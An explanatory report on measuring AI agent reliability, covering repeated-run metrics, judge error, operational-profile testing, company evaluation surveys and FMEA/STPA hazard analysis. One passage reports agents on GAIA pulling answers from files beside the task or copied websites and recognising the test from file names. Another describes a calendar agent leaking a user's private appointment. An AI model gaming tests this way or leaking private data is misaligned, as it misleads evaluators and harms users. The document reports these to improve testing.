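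Toloka, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, did publish such a figure. Its *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports pass^5, the share of tasks solved on all five attempts, for 18 models on routine office tasks. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 52%, and the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, scored 33%. Toloka has a commercial interest in showing that models need more data, but the figure is still more useful than a single average to a company that wants to leave such tasks to an agent without checking each result.

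McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard called STREAM in 2025 to remedy thin reporting. It lists what a developer should disclose about its evaluations when reporting on a new model, beginning with benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. These disclosures include the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score, which let an outsider judge how precise a result is. Following STREAM is voluntary, so a developer that leaves these details out faces no penalty.

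### Checking the grader

More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they can't correct grading errors. If the answer key is wrong, a correct agent fails the task on every run and appears perfectly consistent. When the Princeton team compared the full set of 50 airline tasks with the 26 verified ones, accuracy and predictability were better on the verified tasks, because the faulty tasks had penalised agents for being confident in correct answers.

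Errors can also favour the agent. On GAIA, the Princeton team found that agents could get the correct answers from a file stored next to the task or from websites that had copied the benchmark. Agents could also tell from file names that they were taking a well-known test. The team closed these loopholes before producing its final results.

On another benchmark, CORE-Bench, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher with different software around the model and a few grading errors corrected by hand. The team then declared the benchmark solved.

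Grading is harder still when a second AI model is the judge, as GPT-4o was for the safety scores. The Princeton team acknowledges that this introduces its own reliability problems and plans to compare the model's judgements with those of people. Psychologists have long needed to know whether two examiners would give the same mark, and they have a standard way to check.

The simplest check is to count how often the judge and a person agree, but that can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose both grade 1,000 runs and each flags 50 as violations, but only 10 runs are flagged by both. They agree on those 10 and on the 910 that neither flagged, so their agreement is 92%, even though the judge missed 40 of the 50 violations the person found.

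Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each flagged 5% of runs at random, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. An observed agreement of 92% therefore gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reporting only the 92% would make a poor judge look reliable.

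A judge's errors can also distort the measured failure rate, especially when failures are rare. If an agent truly fails on 1% of tasks, and a judge catches 90% of failures but also wrongly fails 2% of correct results, the measured failure rate would be 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. More runs would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the judge's bias.

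If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can calculate the true failure rate from the reported one. It subtracts the false alarm rate from the reported rate, then divides the result by the share of failures caught minus the false alarm rate. Here, (2.88% − 2%) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 1%. To learn the error rates, people have to grade a sample of runs by hand, with enough real failures in it. For an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks, finding those failures takes about as much work as the original test.

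### Where the variation in a score comes from

Pan and colleagues warn that agents' rankings change with the choice of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the judge, and the software that runs the agent. They recommend separating these influences by estimating variance components, the shares of total variation that come from each source. They point to a 2026 study by Srinivasan that uses this method to check whether one agent is better than another or merely suits the tasks in the test.

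Manufacturers use the same idea to check measuring instruments. Several workers measure the same parts several times each, and engineers work out how much of the variation comes from the parts, from differences between workers and from repeating the measurement. If most of it comes from the workers, buying a better machine tool won't reduce it much. Psychologists call their version generalizability theory and apply it to students, exam questions and examiners. For AI, the sources of variation are the agent, the task, the run and the judge. A tester needs several tasks, several runs per task and several judges to measure the effect of each, so a benchmark with one run per task and one judge can't separate these effects.

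GPT-5.5's results on GAIA allow a partial breakdown of the variance. Its accuracy is 62.8%, so the total variance of a single result is 0.628 × 0.372, or 0.234. The outcome consistency of 0.60, corrected for the five runs, implies that 0.125 of this comes from differences between runs of the same task, which leaves 0.109 from differences between tasks. A tester who ran each task once could not distinguish the variation between runs, which is more than half of the total, from differences in task difficulty.

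These components also show how to spend a testing budget. With n tasks and r runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(task variance)/n + (run variance)/(nr)

The table uses GPT-5.5's figures and treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger collection of similar ones. The margin is for 95% confidence.

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 1 | 165 | ±7.4 points |
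| 165 | 5 | 825 | ±5.6 points |
| 165 | 25 | 4,125 | ±5.1 points |
| 825 | 1 | 825 | ±3.3 points |

Repeating the same tasks soon stops making the average score more precise, because repeats can't show how the agent would do on tasks outside the set. A tester who only wants a precise average should add tasks instead, which is a good reason to run each task once. However, writing and checking 660 new GAIA questions would cost much more than rerunning the old ones.

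This reason is weaker for a leaderboard, where every agent faces the same fixed tasks and readers care about the ranking on those tasks, so all the error comes from differences between runs. For an agent like GPT-5.5, one run of each GAIA task gives a margin of error of ±5.4 points, and five runs reduce it to ±2.4. With one run per task, two such agents would have to score almost 8 points apart for a reader to be confident in their order.

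Different agents also do best on different benchmarks. GPT-5.5 ranks second of 15 for reliability on τ-bench and eighth on GAIA. Its *Agent* page from Princeton University gives a consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other. A company that chose it for its τ-bench ranking would find it less reliable than expected on a job more like GAIA.

### What the repeats cost

The first 21,730 runs on the Princeton team's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, across nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 each on average. The cost varies a great deal between models and tasks, so the figures that follow are rough.

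At that price, running the reliability study's 191 tasks once costs about $350 per model, and running them five times costs about $1,760. The rewordings, faults and format changes add to that. In a response to a consultation on the security of AI agents, Princeton University researchers said the earlier version of the study, which covered 14 models, took over 500 benchmark runs. That is about 18 runs of each benchmark per model, which would cost about $6,300 for one model and $95,000 for 15.

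The second figure is a lot of money for a university group, and the Princeton team thanks OpenAI and Google for computing credits. The first figure is small for a company that trains frontier models. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a ten-minute stall on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs about $33,000, five times the cost of the full set of reliability tests on one model.

Showing that a failure rate is low through failure-free tests costs more. At $1.84 per task, the 299 tasks needed to support a failure rate below 1 in 100 would cost about $550, excluding grading. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would cost about $55,000, and 1 in a million about $5.5 million. Cost is therefore a good explanation for the lack of very strong reliability claims about agents, but it explains much less about why developers don't publish consistency over five or eight runs.

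Incentives are a more likely explanation for that gap. Leaderboards mostly rank models by average accuracy, so a developer that publishes pass^8 may have to show 43% next to a competitor's average accuracy of 90%, even if the competitor's model is no better. No developer gains from being the first to do this, though customers would gain if all of them did. Researchers who write benchmarks face a milder version of the same problem. They pay for the extra runs themselves, and the articles in the Oxford-led review that lacked statistical tests were published anyway.

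Anthropic's 25 trials are the clearest evidence that cost is not the main obstacle, because the company had already paid for the runs. It may well calculate consistency privately and use it to decide when a model is ready. The Princeton team recommends that organisations set minimum thresholds for consistency before they release an agent, but it gives no example of one that does. Developers and researchers have tried repeated-run measures, but no public evidence shows that a poor result has ever delayed a release.

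## AI agents in company use and testing weighted by real demand

A company that uses an AI agent needs to know how often it fails on the company's own requests. Benchmark scores are a poor guide because a benchmark has a different mix of tasks. Software engineers solved this problem for ordinary programs by weighting test results to match real demand, and researchers have extended the method to language models. Companies mostly have people check the agent's work instead.

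### Testing in proportion to use

The method is called operational-profile testing. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, trace the operational profile to an article that the software engineer John Musa published in 1993. The tester takes the profile from records of real use and tests each kind of demand in proportion to its share. With three kinds of demand, shares w and failure rates p, the probability of failure on demand is

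w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Suppose an airline runs an agent that answers questions about flight times, changes bookings and decides refund claims. The airline sorts a month of requests by kind, tests the agent on each kind and gets these results.

| Kind of request | Share of requests | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight times | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Booking changes | 25% | 4% | 1.0% |
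| Refund claims | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| All requests | 100% | | 3.2% |

Refund claims make up 5% of requests but cause almost half of the failures. A test set with equal numbers of each kind of request would give a failure rate of 11.7%. After a storm, refund claims might rise to 15% of requests while questions about flight times fall to 60%. The agent would then fail on 6.1% of requests, with no change to the model. The chance of handling ten requests in a row without a failure would drop from 72% to 53%.

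The airline doesn't have to test in exact proportion, as long as it weights the results afterwards. If it runs 1,000 tests in proportion, only 50 are refund claims. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is then about ±1.0 percentage point for the overall failure rate, but ±13 points for the refund claim rate. If it tests equal numbers of each kind and then applies the weights, the overall margin falls slightly to ±0.9 points, and the margin for refund claims falls to ±5. When the mix changes, the airline can also apply the new shares to the separate rates without running new tests, provided the rate within each kind stays the same. Refund claims after a storm may be harder than usual, and then the 30% failure rate no longer holds.

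The shares are estimates too. When the log of past requests is short, Tunctürk and colleagues allow for this by adding a small number, s, of imaginary requests whose kind is left unspecified. If the log holds M requests, m of them refund claims, the share of refund claims lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). With s = 2 and a log of 20 requests, one of them a refund claim, the share lies between 4.5% and 13.6%, and the overall failure rate between 3.0% and 5.6%. With 2,000 logged requests in the same proportions, both ends of the failure rate's range round to 3.2%. These ranges don't account for the possibility that the logged requests were unusual, so the real uncertainty with only 20 is wider.

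### From classifiers to language models

Statisticians studied how a changing mix of inputs affects AI systems before language models were widely used. A 2021 paper on AI reliability by Hong and colleagues listed an unbalanced mix of inputs among the stresses a tester can apply to a system. Pan, Hong and Xie also cite a study from the same year, by Lian, Freeman, Hong and Deng, on classifiers that see some classes far more often than others. They recommend mixture designs for such tests, which are experiments whose factors are shares that add up to 100%. Such an experiment can show how strongly accuracy depends on the mix, but calculating reliability also requires knowing the mix that users actually send.

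*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds the operational profile into a statistical model. The model groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and divides each domain into narrower subdomains. Results in one subdomain also inform the estimates for others in the same domain, which helps when test data are scarce. Assessors express their initial beliefs as ranges. For example, they might expect 80% to 90% reliability and hold that belief about as firmly as if it rested on 30 to 100 observations. The model returns a range of reliability estimates and the chance that a given number of future tasks will all succeed.

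The tests covered four models on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the questions correctly on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of high-school reading exercises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% on BoolQ and 84.0% on RACE-H. If a tenth of the demand resembles RACE-H and the rest resembles BoolQ, GPT-4o fails on 12.7% of tasks and Sonnet 4.5 on 10.6%. If the shares are reversed, GPT-4o fails on 41.2% and Sonnet 4.5 on 15.4%. The choice between the two models therefore matters much more to a company whose demand mostly resembles RACE-H.

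The study is weaker as a ranking of models. It places GPT-4o second of the four overall, but weighting the accuracies in its table by the shares it used puts GPT-4o last, at about 68%. A simulation offers some support for measuring the profile properly. With 1,900 simulated tasks, using the true shares instead of the benchmarks' sizes cut the error of a simple Bayesian estimate from 1.3 percentage points to 0.8. With 19,000 tasks, the true shares gave a slightly larger error than the benchmarks' sizes, so chance probably explains part of the improvement seen with 1,900.

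Tunctürk and colleagues extended this model to systems in which several agents work together. Their test system reads the European Chemicals Agency's page on a substance and returns the hazard statements listed there. Three models read the same page separately, and the system keeps each statement that most of them report. The team ran each model ten times on each of nine substances. They assumed that 20% of real demands would concern substances with a single hazard statement and 80% would concern substances with several.

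| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure rate, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, observed | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

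Voting protected the system against its weakest model but was not clearly better than the best model alone. Gemini and Qwen together could outvote GPT-5-mini, which never failed, but they never failed on the same run. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 4.3% of runs for substances with several statements. The vote failed once, when a server error removed Gemini's answer and Qwen left out a statement.

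The program that counts the votes can fail as well. If it fails with probability v, and at least two models fail together with probability q, the system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)q

so extra models can never bring the failure rate below v. With v at 5%, the system fails on 8.3% to 10.8% of demands, about as often as Gemini alone.

Uncertainty about the profile mattered less than uncertainty about the models. Letting the share of single-statement substances vary from 5% to 35% widened the calculated range for the vote from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. But the test covered only nine substances, and ten runs on one substance are not ten independent demands. Counting substances instead of runs gave ranges of 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 40.7% for the vote.

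Neither team measured the shares from real use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues took them from the sizes of the benchmarks, and Tunctürk and colleagues declared them. A usage log would not have been enough for the chemical system, because the number of hazard statements is part of the answer the system has to find. Sorting the logged requests would require a feature visible in the request itself, and the authors suggest molecular size. An airline could sort its requests more easily, since customers usually make clear whether they are asking about a refund.

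### Whether an agent has an operational profile

Rabanser and colleagues do not use the classical definition of reliability, partly because they doubt that an agent has a fixed operational profile. An agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list. The software around it and the behavior of its users also keep changing, so nobody can specify its operating conditions. The field has also not settled what counts as an agent's failure. The team would develop the formal theory alongside its measurements, and points out that software reliability engineering also began with counting defects, before it had formal models.

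Pan, Hong and Xie reply in effect that engineers can start with existing methods. They argue that a team should write a reliability case for its agent before giving it more autonomy, then test the agent and monitor it in use. They admit that the field has no agreed definition of AI failure and lacks records of agents' exposure. They therefore disagree with the Princeton team about whether one company can define failure and record exposure for its own agent before the field does.

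Before the airline can calculate a failure rate, it has to decide what counts as a failure, and the Princeton team's worry about this is justified. In one of their examples, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller mentioned a booking reference. Suppose this happens in a tenth of the booking changes that otherwise go well. If the airline counts them as failures, the failure rate for booking changes rises from 4% to 13.6%, and the overall rate from 3.2% to 5.6%. The airline can calculate both figures and say which one it is using, but it can't compare its figure with another airline's unless both use the same definition.

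Next, the airline needs a profile, and some requests will fit none of its three kinds. If these make up 2% of the total and their failure rate is unknown, the overall failure rate lies between 3.1%, if the agent fails on none of them, and 5.1%, if it fails on all of them. That range is still useful. If 30% of requests fit no kind, the range runs from 2.2% to 32.2%, and the airline has learned very little. Operational-profile testing therefore suits an agent with a narrow job, but not a general assistant that browses the web on any topic for anyone, which is the kind of agent the Princeton team has in mind.

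Agents also carry memory from one step to the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that every task starts in a fresh session, and say agent workflows need a different model. The airline can partly avoid this problem by treating a customer's whole conversation as one demand, provided the agent remembers nothing from earlier customers.

New weights can correct for a change in what customers ask, but not for a change in how the agent answers. If the airline replaces the model, all three failure rates in its table may be wrong.

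### What companies do instead

Most agents in company use have narrow jobs. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. In 16 of the 20 teams, the agent follows a workflow that people laid out in advance. Among the surveyed agents in production or pilot use, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Many of these teams could probably list the kinds of demand their agent faces.

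But they seldom test that way. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. In the survey, 74% of respondents said they used human review to evaluate their agents, 52% used a second AI model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules.

The 74% comes from a small sample. Of the 306 responses, 86 concerned agents in production or pilot use, and only 31 of those respondents answered the question about evaluation. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%, and this sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through their own networks and through events linked to Berkeley. Respondents could pick several methods, so the figure shows how many use human review, although the paper describes it as the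 share that depends primarily on it.

A second survey, in *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covered 27 younger AI companies linked to one startup accelerator, out of 50 invited, between December 2025 and January 2026. Seventeen (63%) had low confidence that a new version of their product was better than the last, and two had none. In 19 companies (70.4%), developers did the testing as a side task. Only three had structured test sets with automated evaluation, and seven had no explicit criteria. Most of these companies knew they had a reliability problem, since 16 named unstable output as one of their main technical challenges. Large companies and startups elsewhere may well test more.

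Some of the information these companies collect already reflects the real mix of demand. A/B tests and human review of an agent's output both use real requests. In two of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed, an AI judge rates its confidence in each response, and experts check the low-confidence responses plus a random sample of the rest.

Those checks would be enough to calculate a failure rate. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 of 10,000 responses as doubtful, and experts find 200 of them wrong. The experts also check 300 of the other 9,000 and find three wrong, or 1%. Weighting the two groups by size gives

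0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%

which is operational-profile testing with the judge's confidence in place of the kind of request. None of the study's 13 main findings gives such a rate, though some teams may calculate one privately. Human review itself meets the definition of an adopted method, because teams use it routinely and a reviewer can stop an action. Operational-profile testing of language models is known, and researchers have tried it with assumed shares, but neither survey shows a company using it routinely.

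### Why companies stop at review

A lack of usage data explains why outsiders don't use the method, but not why companies don't. Pan, Hong and Xie note that detailed field data often belong to companies that don't share them, and the two academic teams had to assume their usage profiles. A company that runs an agent can keep its own log, and model developers also have some of this information. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues mention Clio, a system that gathers statistics on the tasks people give to AI while protecting their privacy, and an OpenAI report on how people use ChatGPT. Confidentiality may still make usage data hard to use inside a company, since 69% of the deployed agents in the survey retrieve confidential data.

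Model updates are a better explanation, because they can make earlier test results out of date. Several teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed had fitted their prompts and tests to one model's behavior, and a newer model could break the agent. At least one team therefore kept old models running alongside the new ones.

An agent's performance also depends on the software around the model. Lu and colleagues built a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies and found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53 in OpenAI's Codex. A company that changes this software therefore can't rely on its earlier results, even if it keeps the same model. It also can't always tell when the model has changed. Tunctürk and colleagues accessed GPT-5-mini and Gemini by their general names instead of specifying dated versions, so someone who repeats their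 test later may be testing different models.

Tunctürk and colleagues suggest repeating the assessment whenever the model, the prompts or the mix of demand changes, and holding back a release that does badly. This would take a lot of testing. If an update halved the airline agent's failure rate from 3.2% to 1.6%, the airline would need about 1,400 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. At the Princeton leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run, that costs about $2,600 per version. If a person spends five minutes grading each result, each version takes about 117 hours to grade, or almost three weeks of full-time work. An airline that updates its agent every month would need someone to spend most of their working hours on grading, and in most of the companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed, testing is nobody's main job.

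Small test sets can't replace this work. Nine of the 27 companies relied only on a few model examples that they inspected by hand. With 50 examples drawn from real demand, the airline's old version would get all 50 right 20% of the time, and the improved version 45% of the time. A perfect result would therefore be weak evidence that the new version was better, so the 17 companies with low confidence in their updates may be justified.

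Human review is often cheaper than measuring reliability, and it also prevents harm. Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI coding assistants are widely used despite their imperfect reliability because programmers can reject bad suggestions before they take effect. If reviewers catch nine in ten of the airline agent's errors, customers see a failure rate of 0.32%, and the airline gets this benefit without having to measure anything.

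The cost of review rises with the number of requests, while the cost of a test does not. Checking 100,000 requests a month at one minute each takes about 1,670 hours, or ten full-time employees. If the airline measured failure rates, it could direct review to where it does the most good. Checking only the refund claims takes 83 hours and, with the same reviewers, cuts the overall failure rate from 3.2% to 1.85%. Reviewers also make mistakes, especially if they come to trust the agent. If they catch only half of its errors, the failure rate for customers is five times what the airline expects, and the airline won't know unless somebody checks the reviewers.

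### Who pays for a wrong answer

Courts can make a company pay for its agent's errors, as in a case against Air Canada that Rabanser and colleagues describe. A customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling to a funeral. The chatbot replied that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket, even after the trip. He bought a full-price ticket, but the airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow one after travel. The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked its answer elsewhere. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this defence, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay damages.

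Like Air Canada, Deloitte's Australian firm paid for errors made by AI it had used. Pan, Hong and Xie cite an October 2025 Associated Press story, which reported that the firm would refund part of its fee for a government report containing invented references and a made-up court quotation. Such losses give companies that deploy agents a reason to measure failure rates. Both surveys, conducted more than a year after the Air Canada ruling, found little sign that companies had started to do so, which suggests that incentives are not the whole explanation.

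Companies may lose too little money from their agents' errors to measure how often they occur. At 100,000 requests a month, the airline in the example wrongly decides 1,500 refund claims. If each error costs a customer $500, the total loss is $750,000 a month. If only one affected customer in a hundred pursues the claim, the airline pays $7,500 and customers bear the rest. The airline therefore has much less reason to measure the failure rate than the total harm would suggest. Also, 52% of the agents in the survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues mainly served their company's own employees, who can correct a mistake before it reaches anyone else.

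Insurance could strengthen or weaken a company's incentive to measure how often its AI agents fail, depending on the terms. An insurer that covers AI errors has to estimate how often they happen and how much each one costs. If the insurer charges less for a low measured failure rate, the company can save money by testing. If it charges every customer the same premium, the company gains little from testing. If the policy excludes AI errors, the company pays successful claims itself and has the same reason to measure as it would without insurance.

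## Failure analysis methods that AI teams know and do not use

Measuring how often an agent fails takes hundreds or thousands of graded runs. Engineers can also work out how a system might fail before it has run, with little more than a few informed people, some meetings and a spreadsheet. Two well-known methods for this are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) write in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that developers of software with AI components rarely adopt either, although people who assess AI risks professionally have called both useful.

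### FMEA on one AI product

Radiotherapy clinics use AI software to outline the organs in a patient's scan. Staff review the outlines and export them to the program that plans the radiation dose. *Utilizing process mining in quality management* describes how one clinic's quality team applied FMEA to such software.

The team first listed the steps: someone starts the software, picks a template for the case, reviews and approves the contours, and exports them. An FMEA team asks how each function or step could go wrong, and each answer is a failure mode. One failure mode here is a contour that doesn't match the organ. Its causes include poor images and the limits of the algorithm, and its effect could be that healthy tissue receives a dose meant for the tumour.

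The team then gives each failure mode three scores. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the team expects the failure, and detection is how hard the failure would be to catch in time. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* uses a scale from 1 to 10 for each score. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deals with the failure modes with the highest numbers first. The clinic's table included these four failure modes.

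| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong organ contour | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| Misread image artefact | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| Software integration error | 3 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Too little validation for a disease site | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The team responded with two checklists for staff.

A risk priority number ranks problems but doesn't measure a failure rate. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 3, but nobody has measured how much worse. If the team had used 5 instead of 4 for the more severe effects, the effects would be in the same order of severity, but the first two failure modes would score 30 and no longer tie with the third. Multiplying probabilities does give a failure rate. If the software gets 1 contour in 100 wrong and reviewers miss 1 in 10 of those errors, then 1 contour in 1,000 is wrong and goes unnoticed. Someone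 has to count both the errors and the contours to know these rates.

Pan and colleagues leave the scores out of their FMEA for AI systems. Their table lists twelve failure modes with causes, warning signs and controls. For example, an agent may take an unsafe action because it has more permissions than it needs. One warning sign is an attempt to delete something, and one control is a separate program that must approve the action.

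### Expert scores after a year of use

In spring 2022, University Hospital Würzburg in Germany introduced a radiotherapy machine that uses AI to adapt the treatment plan at each session. Its staff had already listed 122 failure modes in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which led them to limit the machine to the pelvic region at first. The hospital later checked the FMEA against experience.

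*Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) compared the first analysis with 126 irregularities staff had recorded over the year. Many of the predicted failures had happened or nearly happened. The records also included failures nobody had predicted, such as a patient shifting so that the area to be treated no longer fitted the machine's field. The failure mode ranked second in the new analysis was missing from the first because it came from a step the clinic had since added to make treatment safer.

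The most common irregularity in adaptive treatments was an inadequate contour of the area to be treated, which staff recorded 24 times in a year with 400 adaptive sessions. That is a failure rate of 6%, if they recorded every case and each came from a different session. The closest failure mode in the new FMEA ranked only 19th out of 111 for priority, presumably because a doctor checks every contour before treatment.

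The second analysis took the team about 100 hours and preparation took about 100 more, which adds up to about five weeks of full-time work for one person.

### STPA and unsafe control actions

An accident can happen even when every part of a system works as designed. Engineers who use STPA therefore begin with the losses people want to avoid. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. They then ask whether each control action would be unsafe if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, stopped too soon or continued too long. Finally, they look for reasons each unsafe action might occur.

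*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts these steps to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In one example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. The calendar and the email program both work, but the agent commits an unsafe control action by sending private information to people who shouldn't have it. The agent could also cause a loss by sending no email, by sending it before moving the meeting, or by stopping after telling only some of the attendees.

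The researchers turned this analysis into two rules. No email may contain details that should be kept from its recipient, and the agent must email every attendee after each change to an event. Software outside the agent would enforce both rules, so safety wouldn't depend on the model following instructions. In a mathematical model of the system, the rules prevented the leak and still let the agent reschedule meetings. The team had not yet built the enforcement software for a working agent.

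### What practitioners thought of the methods

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies about the social and ethical risks of machine learning for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each of two methods, using a car tyre as the example for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and a new surgical technique for system theoretic process analysis (STPA). The interviewer and participant then discussed the method for ten minutes, and the interviewer asked how the participant would apply it to a system they had already assessed. The order of the methods alternated between interviews.

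Participants strongly agreed that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) would give their work a structure it lacked. Many liked FMEA's ordered steps, and a few said they already did something similar. They also liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what they could lose. But they thought FMEA covered too little of how people use a system, and they asked how to apply either method to a language model that has no single purpose. One researcher said that the functions inside a large model are hard to list because they have no clear boundaries.

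The main obstacles they named were organisational. Companies judge product teams by what they launch and researchers by what they publish, so looking for risks can seem like a delay. In some companies risk reviews are optional for teams, and the people who find a problem may have no power to get it fixed. A product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person.

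*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports from eight interviews that teams mainly used formal methods in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Some organisations avoided looking for hazards because they feared being held responsible for what they found. One participant had tried a new hazard analysis method at a company, which appreciated the thinking it encouraged but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Another had worked for a company that paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later occurred.

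Both studies have limits. Rismani and colleagues recorded first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, and people who praise a method may not be willing to spend weeks using it. Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people and got eight interviews, and they suspect that worries about liability put others off.

### Trials on AI systems

Researchers have since tried the methods on AI systems. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and several of the same colleagues applied both methods to the development of image generators. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted STPA into a guideline for AI systems and tested it with graduate students.

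Hong, Timperley and Kästner used STPA on an assistant that recommends hiking trails through ChatGPT. With help from GPT-4o, they identified 20 groups of people with a stake in the assistant, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. One hazard was that the assistant might recommend a trail in dangerous conditions. GPT-4o could go through all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2.

People then had to judge the 1,159 hazards, which would take about 19 hours at one minute each. The team merged them into 50, and with 10 to 15 possible safeguards for each, a full analysis would have produced 500 to 750 safeguards. They worked on only three of the hazards and found that the analysis could quickly become "unmanageable". This was partly because they included minor losses, such as poor personalisation. A team that considered only serious harm would have a much shorter list.

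AI assistance with failure analysis may save less effort than vendors promise. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) mentions vendors' claims that it cuts certification work by 60% to 80%. The paper also cites a study in which 64% of a language model's responses on hazard analysis contained useful information, so an engineer would have to weed out the rest. It raises the possibility that engineers who start from an AI draft will miss hazards that the draft omits. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) instead used AI as a supplement, asking four models for failure modes that experts might have missed in a radiotherapy planning tool.

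*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) builds an AI tool for hazard analysis and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards it found included a model call that nobody logs and a report that is emailed before anyone has resolved its errors.

### STPA at Google

Google uses STPA on the systems that run its online services. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) illustrates the method with a 2021 outage. A program reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. It received a usage figure that was far too low for one critical service and, as designed, scheduled a cut. The cut was delayed for several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody was notified. When it took effect, it caused a significant outage. Google's engineers had focused much more on how the program calculated quotas than on the feedback it relied on.

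*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that Google's first trial of STPA took two engineers five months of part-time work. The engineers found defects whose early repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Falzone and Sloss put later analyses at some weeks of engineers' time each, and report that these found hundreds of ways things could go wrong, in time to prevent outages. Both recommend the method and write that Google's reliability engineers have adopted the accident model behind it, though a Google web page says only that the company is "exploring" that model. Google's engineers keep running STPA on new systems and fixing what they find, so the method comes close to being adopted there.

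Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, describe nothing comparable in their published safety frameworks. Mylius found that these frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. One of the frameworks belongs to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The company clearly has people who know STPA and the money to use it. Tim Falzone, who co-wrote the reliability article, advised on the company's image generator study. DeepMind may use STPA without publishing the results, but if it doesn't, ignorance and cost are unlikely to be the reasons. Incentives may explain it, since an outage costs Google money more directly than a model's wrong answer does.

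### From knowing to using

Everett Rogers argued in *Diffusion of Innovations* that people adopt a practice sooner if it fits the way they already work and brings visible benefits. He also observed that preventive measures spread slowly because their benefit is that something bad doesn't happen. These points help explain the hesitation of the practitioners interviewed, who found the methods foreign to their engineering culture and wanted concrete evidence that STPA works before they would explore it.

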